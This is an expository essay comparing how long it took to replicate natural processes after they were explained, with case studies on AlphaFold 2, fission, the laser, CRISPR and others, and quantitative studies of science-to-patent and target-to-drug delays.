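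The related sequences are useful because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. Suppose a large amino acid touches a small one. If a mutation replaces the small one with a bigger one, the protein may no longer fit together unless the large one is also replaced by a smaller one. Such paired changes accumulate over millions of years, so two positions that tend to change together are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. Biologists were trying to use these correlations by 1994, but for years they could not separate the pairs that touch from those with only an indirect connection. Better statistical methods began to solve that problem around 2010.

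AlphaFold 2 has no fixed formula for these correlations. Its first part repeatedly updates two tables, one of the related sequences and one of every pair of amino acids. The updates are designed to make the entries for different pairs consistent, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. The second part treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece and moves the pieces into place in three dimensions. The program then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

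DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results, had released by April 2018. It then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins and trained a new copy on both the experimental structures and the high-confidence predictions. Training ran on 128 processor cores for about eleven days, a modest amount of computation even by 2020 standards.

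The designers built in some physical knowledge, mostly geometry. The network treats a rotated protein as the same protein, and it starts with the rigid shape of each link in the chain. But the designers didn't give it a formula for hydrogen bonds, which hold much of a protein together, and it often breaks the chain while arranging the pieces. A conventional physics program then adjusts the result. Jumper and colleagues found that this removes impossible contacts between atoms but doesn't improve accuracy.

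Taking away data hurt more. Without two large collections of sequences, the average score fell by 6.1 points, and accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. The design of the network evidently also mattered a great deal. Other teams in 2020 could use the same public archive, and several used the largest of DeepMind's sequence collections, yet the typical error of the next best method was 2.8 ångströms, against 0.96 for AlphaFold 2.

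AlphaFold 2 doesn't predict the order in which parts of a protein chain fold, how long they take or where they go wrong. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network and watched the prediction improve from one to the next. But these are stages of a calculation, and because the training data contained only finished structures, there is no particular reason to expect them to match the stages of real folding.

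### Simulating a chain and designing a new one

Simulation comes closer to copying the mechanism. A *molecular dynamics* program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. A typical protein can take longer than a millisecond to fold, and small errors in the forces can make the simulated chain fold into the wrong shape.

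In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research in New York used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate twelve small proteins folding and unfolding. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) says that simulations of such fast-folding proteins agree well with experiment. But Bouatta and colleagues say the method is limited to proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, whereas AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structure of a chain of 2,180. Bustamante and colleagues add that researchers chose, or even engineered, the simulated proteins to be small and fold quickly. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the physics is roughly right, but they do little to show that anyone could use it on an ordinary protein.

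Protein designers work in the other direction, choosing a shape and then looking for a sequence that folds into it. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington made Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold never seen in nature. Its crystal structure matched the design to within about 1.2 ångströms. Their software, Rosetta, combined approximate physical energies with statistics from known proteins.

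Engineers could design a protein 17 years before they could reliably predict a protein's structure. Designers can choose an unusually stable sequence and discard their failures, while predictors have to work with whatever sequence evolution produced. Designers also don't have to reproduce the folding process. Top7's designers replaced evolution's search for a sequence with their own, but bacteria built the chain and it folded by itself.

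Learned systems have since taken over much of the design work. Baker's group published RFdiffusion in 2023. It starts with a random cloud of amino-acid positions and gradually removes the randomness until a plausible protein backbone remains. A second network then picks a sequence for it. In 2025 Chai Discovery reported that about 16 per cent of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model attached to their intended targets, in tests of at most 20 designs per target. That would be a poor success rate for a prediction program, but a drug developer may need only one antibody that works. *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) describes the whole field as moving toward design. According to *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), AI companies and independent researchers had reported by early December 2026 that general-purpose AI agents could also do some protein design.

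### How long each one took

| Clock starts | Clock stops | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1961: Anfinsen's group refolds ribonuclease | 2003: Top7 | 42 years |
| 1961: the same | 2004: a blind prediction comes close to atomic accuracy | 43 years |
| 1961: the same | 2011: simulations fold a set of small, fast proteins | 50 years |
| 1961: the same | 2020: AlphaFold 2 predicts most single proteins | 59 years |
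| 1961: the same | Simulations fold ordinary proteins routinely | at least 65 years, unfinished |
| A general account of folding routes, still missing | 2020: AlphaFold 2 | negative, by more than 6 years |

Starting from 1973 would shorten each of the first five intervals by 12 years. The 2004 prediction came from Baker's group, whose model of one small protein was 1.5 ångströms from the crystal structure. The Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* presents it as the first of its kind. It should count as a first replication, since the definition requires only one success, but other methods kept failing at most hard targets for more than a decade.

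The bigger difficulty is deciding what AlphaFold 2 replicated. A cell turns a sequence into a folded molecule, while AlphaFold 2 turns it into a list of coordinates, which cannot do a protein's work, such as digesting food. AlphaFold 2 has matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements, but it is a functional substitute only if the function is to get from the sequence to the right shape. The 59 years are therefore not quite comparable with flight's 93, where the machine physically did what a bird does.

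If AlphaFold 2 is a substitute, it also makes sense to measure its lag from the ideas it depends on. That lag is 26 years from the 1994 attempts to find contacts between amino acids through correlated mutations, or 3 years from the 2017 publication of the transformer, the type of neural network it adapts. The 3-year lag starts from an advance in computer science, not from when biologists understood proteins.

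### Whether AlphaFold solved protein folding

Lupas and colleagues argue that, for most proteins that fold, a program with access to the databases can now deduce the shape from the sequence. They regard it as "semantics" to object that a solution must bring understanding or work from a single sequence. They also suspect that the problem was too hard for human minds, in which case anyone who insisted on an explanation first might have waited forever. Results since 2020 support them on accuracy. The *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved" and reports that at least one team predicted the correct fold for every target in 2024.

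The single-sequence objection has also weakened. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that ESMFold, a program from Meta, predicts a structure without collecting related sequences for each new protein. But it can do this only because its language model was trained on a very large number of sequences, so it gets the evolutionary data from training instead of from the input.

Bustamante and colleagues argue that after almost seven decades, nobody has found the "folding code", a set of general rules that connects a sequence to the way it folds. They call AlphaFold a black box that explains little about the process. It doesn't explain why a mutation makes a protein misfold, at what point folding goes wrong, or why some proteins need help from others to fold. Griffié and colleagues argue much the same and add that a correct final structure isn't enough to tell whether a protein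 will fold properly in a crowded cell or form clumps like those in Alzheimer's disease. Bustamante and two of his co-authors also helped write that paper, so it isn't independent support.

The two sides mostly agree about the facts. Lupas and colleagues also say that the folding route, the protein's movements and its response to other molecules are outside AlphaFold 2's scope. The two sides disagree about what a solution has to include, and each can cite one of the three original questions in support.

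The missing explanation seems to cause some failures of prediction. Bouatta and colleagues warned that a method based on families of proteins might miss the effect of a single mutation and might perform poorly on proteins with few relatives. Antibodies are similarly hard to predict because an antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history for a program to use. However, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on a protein from the COVID-19 virus even though the protein had only a few dozen related sequences. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the number of relatives made little difference in 2024, although few of that year's prediction targets had a small number.

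Bouatta and colleagues compare AlphaFold 2 to a new experimental technique, which seems about right. When John Kendrew's group obtained the first structure of a protein in 1958, they were struck by how irregular it was, and the structure did not explain why the chain took that shape. A prediction as accurate as a measurement doesn't explain this either. Bouatta and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually extract physical insight from the trained network, as others hope to do with AI systems whose abilities current theory can't explain.

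### What understanding contributed

AlphaFold 2 depended on existing scientific knowledge. Anfinsen's result gave engineers good reason to believe that a sequence has a definite shape to predict. Evolutionary biology suggested where to look for contacts, and geometry limited the arrangements that the network had to consider. Physicists' understanding of how crystals scatter X-rays made it possible to determine most of the structures used in training. AlphaFold 2 looks much less like a shortcut if we include the archive of those structures, which took decades of work and, by Lupas and colleagues' account, many billions of dollars in public money.

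But the network uses examples in place of the missing part of the theory. It does not calculate the free energy that Anfinsen thought determined the result, and its designers didn't have to choose between the funnel and foldon accounts of folding. General-purpose coding agents also depend on data. Zheng reports that these agents predict structures reasonably well when they can consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they can't.

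RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds, and Bustamante and colleagues point out that its folding is much better understood than that of proteins. Simple pairing rules account for most of the energy, so researchers can work out the paired sections first and then how those sections pack together. This better understanding has not made RNA easier to predict. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that almost all predictions of RNA in 2024 were poor unless a similar structure was already known, and that learned methods did no better than traditional ones. The programs got most of the standard pairs right, which theory covers, but did badly on the irregular ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason for the poor predictions is that the Protein Data Bank has far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from, though they acknowledge that RNA may simply be harder.

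## Cases chosen to test the pattern: fast, slow and reversed

Controlled flight came 93 years after its principle date, controlled fusion 83 years and reliable protein prediction 59. These delays of about a lifetime may not be typical, because people remember such cases partly for how long they took or how suddenly they ended. Other inventions came much faster, and some came before anyone could explain how they worked.

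| Case | Principle date | First replication | L | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR gene editing | 2012 | 2013 | under 1 year | Adapting a bacterial enzyme to human cells |
| Gecko adhesion | 2002 | 2003 | about 1 year | Making plastic hairs fine enough |
| Fission chain reaction | 1939 | 1942 | 4 years | Obtaining pure graphite and uranium |
| Radio waves | 1865 | 1887 | 22 years | Finding a way to detect them |
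| Maser | 1917 | 1954 | 37 years | Waiting for somebody to try |
| Laser | 1917 | 1960 | 43 years | The same |
| Vaccination | 1876 | 1796 | −80 years | Testing a piece of folk knowledge |
| Nitrogen fixation | 1992 | 1909 | −83 years | Finding a catalyst and the right conditions |
| Steam engine | 1824 | 1712 | −112 years | Making a large piston and cylinder work reliably |

These lags show what is possible but not how common it is, since anyone who goes looking for extreme cases will find some.

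### Fission: four years to a chain reaction

A splitting uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, tens of millions of times as much energy as a burning carbon atom. To use that energy, physicists needed a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others. They thought of this almost at once. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought news of fission to the United States in January 1939, and he and Fermi soon discussed a possible chain reaction at a conference in Washington, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). By April, two teams at Columbia University had published measurements showing that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons.

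Whether the reaction keeps going depends on the *reproduction factor*, k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron gives rise to in the next generation. After n generations,

neutrons = starting neutrons × kⁿ

If k is below 1, every burst dies away. But uranium constantly gives off a few stray neutrons, so the count in a pile settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the strays alone would produce, or 100 times if k is 0.99. The count keeps climbing only when k passes 1. On 2 December 1942 Fermi therefore had a colleague pull out the last control rod a little at a time, and waited after each pull to see whether the count would level off.

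Getting k above 1 took most of the four years. Some neutrons escaped from the pile, and impurities absorbed others. The pile also needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Graphite was the only suitable one available in sufficient quantity and purity. Fermi's group began measuring arrangements of graphite and uranium in July 1941, and the project built thirty trial piles that were too small to sustain a reaction. By July 1942 the measurements were good enough to choose a design. But manufacturers had almost no pure uranium metal until November, so most of the uranium in the pile was oxide.

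The finished pile contained almost 400 tons of graphite and about 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide, according to OSTI, and it produced half a watt. Its neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,150 generations. If the design theory is dated to July 1942, theory took about 3.4 years and building took five months.

### The laser: forty years from prediction to device

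In 1916 Albert Einstein worked out that light can make an atom with surplus energy emit more light of the same wavelength, and his paper reached a wider readership in 1917. Physicists call this *stimulated emission*. For atoms with two energy levels, *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature* (2021) gives the power that they absorb from a beam:

P = hν × w × (N₀ − N₁)

Here hν is the energy of one photon, w is the rate at which the beam switches each atom between the levels, N₀ is the number of atoms in the lower level and N₁ is the number in the upper one. Normally N₀ is larger, so the atoms absorb light. If N₁ is larger, a condition called *population inversion*, P becomes negative and the beam gains power. Lasers amplify light this way, and their predecessor, the maser, amplifies microwaves the same way.

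Heat alone never produces an inversion. At room temperature, only about one atom in 10³⁰ has enough energy to emit red light. At the first maser's microwave wavelength, the upper level holds about 99.6 molecules for every 100 in the lower one, but an inversion requires more than 100.

According to Hecht's *The Discovery of the Laser*, experiments in the 1920s confirmed stimulated emission, but physicists thought it was only of academic interest. Since a principle date requires evidence, a strict reader could count the laser's lag from about 1928, which would cut it from 43 years to 32.

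Charles Townes, who led the team that built the first maser, asks in *The first laser* why nobody had invented the laser by 1930, when some physicists already understood everything necessary. The engineer John Whinnery, in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers*, thinks the technology of the 1930s was good enough to build some lasers, such as the helium-neon laser. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, scientists had both the optical techniques and the theory by then, but "nothing pushed these together". In 1939 the Soviet physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed amplifying light by stimulated emission, but he didn't pursue the idea.

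The difficulty is easy to underestimate in hindsight. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) describes how Ali Javan's team at Bell Laboratories needed more than two years to make the first helium–neon laser, even with a published theory and a generous budget. Their mirrors consisted of many thin layers on adjustable hinges, and earlier versions failed. Whinnery also says that researchers had to develop considerable technique before "simple" lasers became simple. A laser could probably have been built in 1935, but a small group with no particular reason to expect success might well have given up.

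Radar research eventually led to the maser. Townes had worked on radar during the Second World War, and afterwards Columbia had microwave equipment and military money. The US Navy wanted beams of ever shorter wavelengths and asked a committee of physicists to work out how to make them. In 1951, frustrated that the committee had no answer, Townes realised that molecules could generate the waves if more of them were in the upper energy level than the lower. His group separated high-energy ammonia molecules from the rest, sent them into a metal cavity and had a maser working by 1954.

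Townes ignored Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, and others who told him he was wasting his time, according to Cowen in *Laser pioneer reflects on making Einstein’s idea real*. Townes says in the interview that he was lucky to have tenure. Even well-established scientists thought such a device impossible, according to Physics World's *Reflections on the life of a laser pioneer*.

Most researchers then expected infrared to be the next step and visible light to be harder still. In 1957 Townes found from his equations that visible light would need no more high-energy atoms than infrared, and physicists already knew how to handle visible light. But a maser's cavity was about as large as one wavelength, and nobody could build one that small for light. Townes's brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow suggested a long, narrow cavity with a mirror at each end. They published the design in December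 1958. Seventeen months later, on 16 May 1960, Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories operated the first laser.

### Why one took four years and the other forty

The gap between fission and the laser nearly disappears if we measure from when somebody began trying. The Columbia teams started counting neutrons in February 1939, and Fermi's pile worked 3.8 years later. The maser took about three years from Townes's idea in 1951, and the laser took 2.7 years from his first notes on it in September 1957. For most of the forty years before those notes, hardly anyone was working on the problem.

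Within weeks of fission's discovery, physicists had an idea of how it could be used, and a war soon made developing it urgent. Stimulated emission, by contrast, had no obvious use. Even after Maiman's success, Townes recalls, people called the laser "a solution looking for a problem". Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student who independently designed a laser in 1957, was unusual in listing uses for it straight away, from radar to heating hydrogen until it fused.

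The effort differed just as much. According to a joke among its builders, Fermi's pile cost a million and a half dollars, and the army was negotiating for a $350 million plutonium plant based on the same principle before anyone knew the pile would work. Nobody spent anything comparable on stimulated emission before the war. By 1959, the US defence department's new research agency had given Gould's employer $999,000 to develop a laser, though the company had asked for only $300,000.

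But money didn't decide who won. Gould's project was secret and he couldn't get clearance to work on it, while Maiman won with one assistant and his employer's funds. Schawlow had publicly dismissed the kind of ruby Maiman used, and another researcher had estimated that it turned only about 1 per cent of the light it absorbed into the light a laser needs. Maiman doubted the figure, measured it himself and got nearly 100 per cent. He calculated that even the brightest continuous lamp would barely be enough, so he used a photographic flash lamp he found in a catalogue.

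Maiman's laser therefore produced only short pulses, while most of his rivals wanted a continuous beam. Rick Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that Maiman won partly because his rivals' designs, though more practical, were much harder to get right. Maiman did not see a bright beam at first, and his evidence that the laser worked was that the ruby's light had narrowed in wavelength, as Schawlow and Townes had predicted.

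Missing components explain less of the delay than one might expect. Fission was engineered quickly, even though it needed graphite and uranium of a purity and quantity that nobody had produced before. The laser took much longer, although the first one needed only a ruby, some silver and a lamp from a catalogue. Its builders would have lacked some of what they needed earlier, since synthetic rubies and flash lamps had improved a great deal since 1917. But a shortage of parts delays a project much less when governments are determined to make them.

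War alone could explain the difference, and two cases can't rule that out. German physicists knew of the same discovery, saw the same use for it and were fighting in the same war, yet their last experimental pile, at Haigerloch in early 1945, still could not sustain a chain reaction. They had much less money and had rejected graphite after testing samples that were evidently too impure. So an urgent use was not enough without the materials and the effort.

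Neither invention copied anything people had seen in nature. Geologists discovered in 1972 that uranium deposits in Gabon had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago. Natural lasers also exist, for example in carbon dioxide high in the atmospheres of Mars and Venus. Astronomers had long known that gases in space might amplify light but did not take the possibility seriously before the first maser, according to *Photonic Astronomy and Quantum Optics*. People who wanted to fly could point to birds, but Townes had no natural example to offer Rabi. Fermi had none either, so that lack can't explain the difference between the two cases.

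### Radio waves without an obvious use

Radio had a delay much like the laser's. In 1865 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell published equations that describe light as a wave of electric and magnetic fields. The equations also allow much longer waves, which Maxwell did not try to make. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz made them in 1887 by driving sparks across a gap between two metal rods. He detected the waves when much fainter sparks jumped a tiny gap in a wire loop some distance away.

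Spark coils had existed since the 1850s, so the equipment to make the waves was available when Maxwell wrote, but hardly anybody was looking for a way to detect them. The inventor David Hughes probably detected them by accident in 1879, but leading scientists told him he was seeing a known effect, and he dropped the work. Counting Hughes would cut the lag from 22 years to 14, but his case resembles Fermi's 1934 experiment, which produced fission without anyone recognising it.

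Hertz was testing a theory and saw no practical use for the waves. The Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi wanted to send telegrams without wires. In 1895, eight years after Hertz's experiment and thirty after Maxwell's paper, he sent signals more than a kilometre. Other researchers had already found a better detector, a tube of metal filings that conducts electricity when a wave reaches it. Marconi added tall aerials and a connection to the ground, which greatly increased the range.

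### CRISPR and gecko tape

Two recent cases were faster than fission, without the pressure of a war. One is gene editing with CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of many bacteria. These bacteria store fragments of DNA from viruses that have attacked them. RNA copies of the fragments guide an enzyme to matching viral DNA, which it cuts. In June 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed how one such enzyme, Cas9, finds its target. They also combined its two guiding RNAs into one, which researchers can design to match the DNA they want to cut. In January 2013 several groups reported using Cas9 to edit DNA in human cells.

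Those groups mainly had to adapt the gene for Cas9 to human cells and add a tag to carry the enzyme into the nucleus. Biologists had been editing genes for years with other enzymes that were harder to use, so they already knew what to do with a new one. They also took Cas9 ready-made from a bacterium, which makes this lag hard to compare with the lag for a machine built from scratch. The lag would grow to about six years if counted from 2007, when researchers showed that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses.

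Practical use took longer. In November 2023, 11 years after the mechanism became clear, British regulators approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR therapy, for two inherited blood diseases. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them so they make a form of haemoglobin that people normally stop making after birth, and put them back. Developing the treatment and testing it in patients took most of those years.

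Geckos climb glass with millions of fine hairs on their toes, each split into hundreds of finer tips. In 2002 Kellar Autumn and colleagues found that the hairs stick about equally well to surfaces that attract water and surfaces that repel it. This was good evidence that the hairs stick by van der Waals forces, the weak attraction between any two surfaces that are close enough. It also suggested that the size and shape of the hairs mattered more than what they were made of, so engineers could try plastic.

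Andre Geim's group at the University of Manchester made a gecko-inspired tape in 2003, with plastic hairs about two thousandths of a millimetre long. A square centimetre could support roughly 300 grams. But the hairs soon clumped together, and the tape lost its grip after a few uses. A gecko can use its toes thousands of times, and they shed dirt as it walks. The tape was also too slow and expensive to make in large sheets. In 2014, 12 years after scientists explained how geckos stick, engineers at Stanford University reported that a person had climbed a glass wall using pads with a later gecko-inspired adhesive.

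Both explanations were almost instructions, because Doudna and Charpentier's team identified the few parts needed to cut DNA, and Autumn's group identified which feature of the hair to copy. The principle date and the design-theory date were therefore nearly the same. In fusion they were at least 16 years apart, because researchers who knew which nuclei fuse in the Sun still did not know how to confine a plasma.

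### Devices that came before the explanation

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and outside air pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. According to Whinnery, historians generally think thermodynamics grew out of efforts by Carnot and others to improve the steam engine, so in this case the machine led to the science.

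Newcomen still benefited from earlier science. In 1654 Otto von Guericke showed in Germany that air pressure could hold two halves of an evacuated sphere together against teams of horses. Measured from that demonstration, the engine's lag is +58 years. The lag of −112 years means only that he didn't need a theory of heat.

Nitrogen fixation is a clearer case of functional substitution. Plants need nitrogen but can't use it directly from the air, because its atoms come in tightly bound pairs. Some bacteria split the pairs at ordinary temperatures with an enzyme called nitrogenase. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber did it with heat, high pressure and a metal catalyst:

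N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Between 1909 and 1913, Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF tested thousands of possible catalysts and developed steel vessels that hot hydrogen would not crack. They opened a factory in 1913. Biologists did not determine the structure of nitrogenase until 1992, which is a strict date for understanding the enzyme. Starting from 1960, when biochemists got it to work reliably outside living bacteria, would give a lag of −51 years.

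Haber needed thermodynamics to calculate how much ammonia to expect at each temperature and pressure, but he did not need to understand nitrogenase. Without thermodynamics, which had grown out of work on the steam engine, he might not have found the right conditions.

Vaccination came closer to being developed without any theory. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner tested a country belief that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not get smallpox. He infected a boy with cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Eighty years later, Robert Koch showed that a particular bacterium causes anthrax, strong evidence that germs cause disease.

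Jenner's vaccine worked even though he didn't know about germs, but that ignorance limited what anyone could do next. He was lucky that smallpox had a mild relative. Doctors had no vaccine against another human disease until the 1880s, by which time Louis Pasteur and others had learned to grow and weaken germs on purpose.

### Uncertain and confused communities

Korzekwa, who worked on the history of technology at AI Impacts, found that experts usually disagree right up to a breakthrough about which methods will work. Some of the scientists who developed the atomic bomb expected the first one to fail. The team behind the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and this disagreement eventually led to the cable's failure.

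Korzekwa distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from confusion, which is a lack of basic understanding. Researchers in an uncertain community agree on the outline of the problem and mostly know what they don't know. Those working on penicillin, for example, disagreed about how stable it was and whether it would cure patients, but agreed that the mould made a substance that stopped bacteria growing. Researchers in a confused community don't agree even on the outline. Korzekwa has suggested that important breakthroughs have come from uncertain communities but not from confused ones.

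Fission and the laser both fit this pattern well. In 1939 nobody knew whether k, the neutron multiplication factor, could exceed 1, but physicists knew that a chain reaction depended on it. After 1958, several laboratories disagreed about the best material for a laser, but all were trying to produce a population inversion. If the pattern holds, forecasters should give more weight to whether experts agree on the problem than to whether they agree on the answer.

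The reversed cases count against the claim. Newcomen's contemporaries had no correct theory of heat, and even Carnot treated heat as a kind of fluid. Many doctors in Jenner's time blamed epidemics on bad air. Korzekwa has acknowledged that flight may be a counterexample too, since people were still quite confused about it in 1903. He could reply that these inventors understood the part they needed, such as air pressure for Newcomen or measured lift for the Wrights. But that defence makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because every successful inventor must have understood something.

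The sample is also skewed, because many of Korzekwa's examples come from an AI Impacts project that looked for sudden jumps in technology, and nearly all are successes. To show that confused communities seldom succeed, someone would need to list confused communities without knowing how they turned out, then count the successes. Korzekwa admits the bias in his sample and says he isn't sure how to make the distinction more precise. He also gives a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of the patterns in his essay is mostly wrong.

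Korzekwa's observation about disagreement is better supported, though it may be less surprising than it looks. A working device settles arguments, so we should expect more disagreement before one exists. If AI fits the pattern, he writes, researchers will probably keep disputing whether transformative systems are feasible, and which methods could produce them, until somebody demonstrates one. He doubts that AI will fit all his patterns, but if it fits this one, disagreement among researchers is weak evidence that such systems are far away.

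## What large samples of patents, drugs and energy technologies show

Researchers have also measured delays across millions of patents and across the new drugs that US regulators approved over five years, which reduces the risk of selecting only memorable examples. These studies all measure the time between events with dated records, such as the publication of a paper or the approval of a drug, rather than the time from explaining a natural process to replicating it. The delays they find also depend heavily on how far back the researchers look.

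### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending had paid off. For Project Hindsight, teams of engineers and scientists studied 20 weapon systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines and a cargo aircraft. Each team identified technology that the system's predecessor had lacked and traced it back to "events", in which somebody had a new idea and tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports 710 events. The teams considered only work done since the Second World War and had about three months for each system.

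Basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to go from conception to use in a weapon system. Some undirected research, done to extend knowledge, took 20 years or more. An early version of the findings described the contribution of recent undirected research as very small. The department rewrote that passage after the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds such research, expressed concern, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019).

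The National Science Foundation commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)*, which followed civilian innovations such as the videotape recorder, the electron microscope and the contraceptive pill back much further than 20 years. TRACES concluded that every innovation studied originated in "nonmission" research, meaning work done without a particular application in mind. Such research accounted for about 70 per cent of the events it traced.

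Critics of Hindsight attacked its short look-back, and the TRACES figures allow a rough test of how much that mattered. By 20 years before an innovation, 70 per cent of the nonmission events had already happened, but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented events, which had a specific application in view. Suppose TRACES had found 100 events, 70 of them nonmission, and had then ignored everything more than 20 years old. The number of nonmission events left would be

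70 × 0.30 = 21

About 19 of the other 30 events would remain if all 30 were mission-oriented research, and up to 30 would remain if they were all late development work. The nonmission share would therefore fall from 70 per cent to between 41 and 53 per cent.

A short look-back therefore misses most of the undirected research, but it doesn't make that research's contribution look very small. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine lists other differences between the two studies that may matter more. Hindsight covered upgrades of existing weapons, such as the step from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II, while TRACES covered new products. The TRACES teams each classified events independently, under looser definitions. The sponsors also had opposite interests, since the Department of Defense wanted efficient weapons programmes and the NSF wanted a case for funding undirected research.

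The magazine also defends the 20-year limit by arguing that a longer window might have added little, because Hindsight found far fewer events in the earliest years it covered. But that decline may partly reflect missing evidence, since the teams relied on old files and the memories of hundreds of people, and both become less complete with age. Hindsight's director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, accepted that people who knew nothing of the physics of electrons in solids could hardly have invented the transistor.

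One of Hindsight's findings doesn't depend on the look-back. Managers started developing the LANCE missile after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed, yet about 41 per cent of the missile's events came after development had begun. Isenson argued that this was because engineers judge a new system by extrapolating from experience, and a more advanced system requires more extrapolation. The design-theory date may therefore be hard to recognise at the time, because builders can wrongly believe they have passed it.

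### Following citations from patents to papers

In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University published a network that used citations, rather than interviews, to link nearly 5 million US patents filed from 1976 to 2015 to 32 million papers published from 1945 to 2013. They measured the distance between a paper and a patent by counting the citation steps between them (Kellogg Insight, *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*, 2017).

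Suppose a computer scientist cites a 1990 mathematics paper in a 1998 article, and an inventor cites that article in a 2004 patent application. The article has a distance of 1 and a lag of 6 years. The mathematics paper, which no patent cites directly, has a distance of 2 and a lag of 14 years. Patents also have distances. A new patent that cites the 2004 patent but no papers has a distance of 2.

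On average, about 6 years passed between a paper and the application for a patent that cited it directly. Indirect links typically formed within 20 years. Eighty per cent of papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents connected back to a paper. Jones concluded that discoveries yield benefits in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years".

The data could hardly have shown much longer delays, because a patent filed in 1976 could be linked only to papers from the previous 31 years, and no link could span more than 70 years. The data also had almost no way to show an invention preceding the science behind it, since inventors can cite only what already exists. A modern equivalent of Newcomen's engine, which worked before anyone had a theory of heat, would probably fall among the 39 per cent of patents with no link to a paper, along with many patents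 for locks and envelopes.

A short citation lag can also hide a long scientific history. A 1960 patent for an improved laser that cited Schawlow and Townes's 1958 design would show a lag of two years, although Einstein had published the principle 43 years before the patent.

A citation also doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper, because applicants have to list relevant earlier work whether or not they used it. In *In-Text Patent Citations*, Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2019) compared the papers listed on patents' front pages, which researchers commonly use to measure what inventors knew, with those cited in the text. Only 24 per cent of the front-page citations also appeared in the text, and only 31 per cent of the citations in the text appeared on the front page. Two reasonable ways of identifying the science an inventor used therefore give largely different lists.

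The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, reports a longer delay, averaging 10 years from a scientific article's publication to its first citation in a patent. WIPO measures forward from the article, whereas Ahmadpoor and Jones measured back from the patent to get their 6 years. This may explain some of the difference, because researchers publish more papers every year, so looking back from a patent turns up a disproportionate number of recent ones.

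Engineers show no clear sign of getting faster at using science. Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, found that the average delay between a scientific finding and its use in a clean-energy patent had risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. The science may have become harder to apply, or inventors may have more old papers to cite. By contrast, WIPO reports that the wait for a patent's first citation from another country has halved over the past 50 years. Inventors now learn of one another's work sooner, but they may not be any faster at turning science into devices.

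### From a drug target to an approved drug

Drug approvals have exact dates, so most of the disagreement about drugs concerns when to start the clock. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2010 to 2014. Most drugs act on a target, such as a protein in the patient or in a virus. McNamee and her co-authors counted the papers about each target in PubMed, a database of medical research, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the running total, N:

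log N = log L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the number of papers at which the curve levels off, r is the growth rate, t is the year and t₀ is the midpoint. They defined the *initiation* of research as the point where the curve of log N bends upwards most sharply, and called the target *established* where the curve bends downwards most sharply. These points fall at

t = t₀ ± 1.32/r

For a target whose total eventually levels off at 10,000 papers, initiation comes after about 7 papers and the established point after about 1,400.

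The method worked for the targets of 102 of the drugs. The median time from initiation to approval was 36 years. Targets took 25 years to become established and the first clinical trials began after 28, so most of the time went on research before anyone tested a drug on people. No drug was approved before its target was established. Drugs that entered trials after that point spent an average of 8.5 years in them, compared with 11.5 years for those that entered earlier. This suggests that better knowledge of a target speeds up development, although McNamee and colleagues had no data on failed drugs and don't claim to have shown causation.

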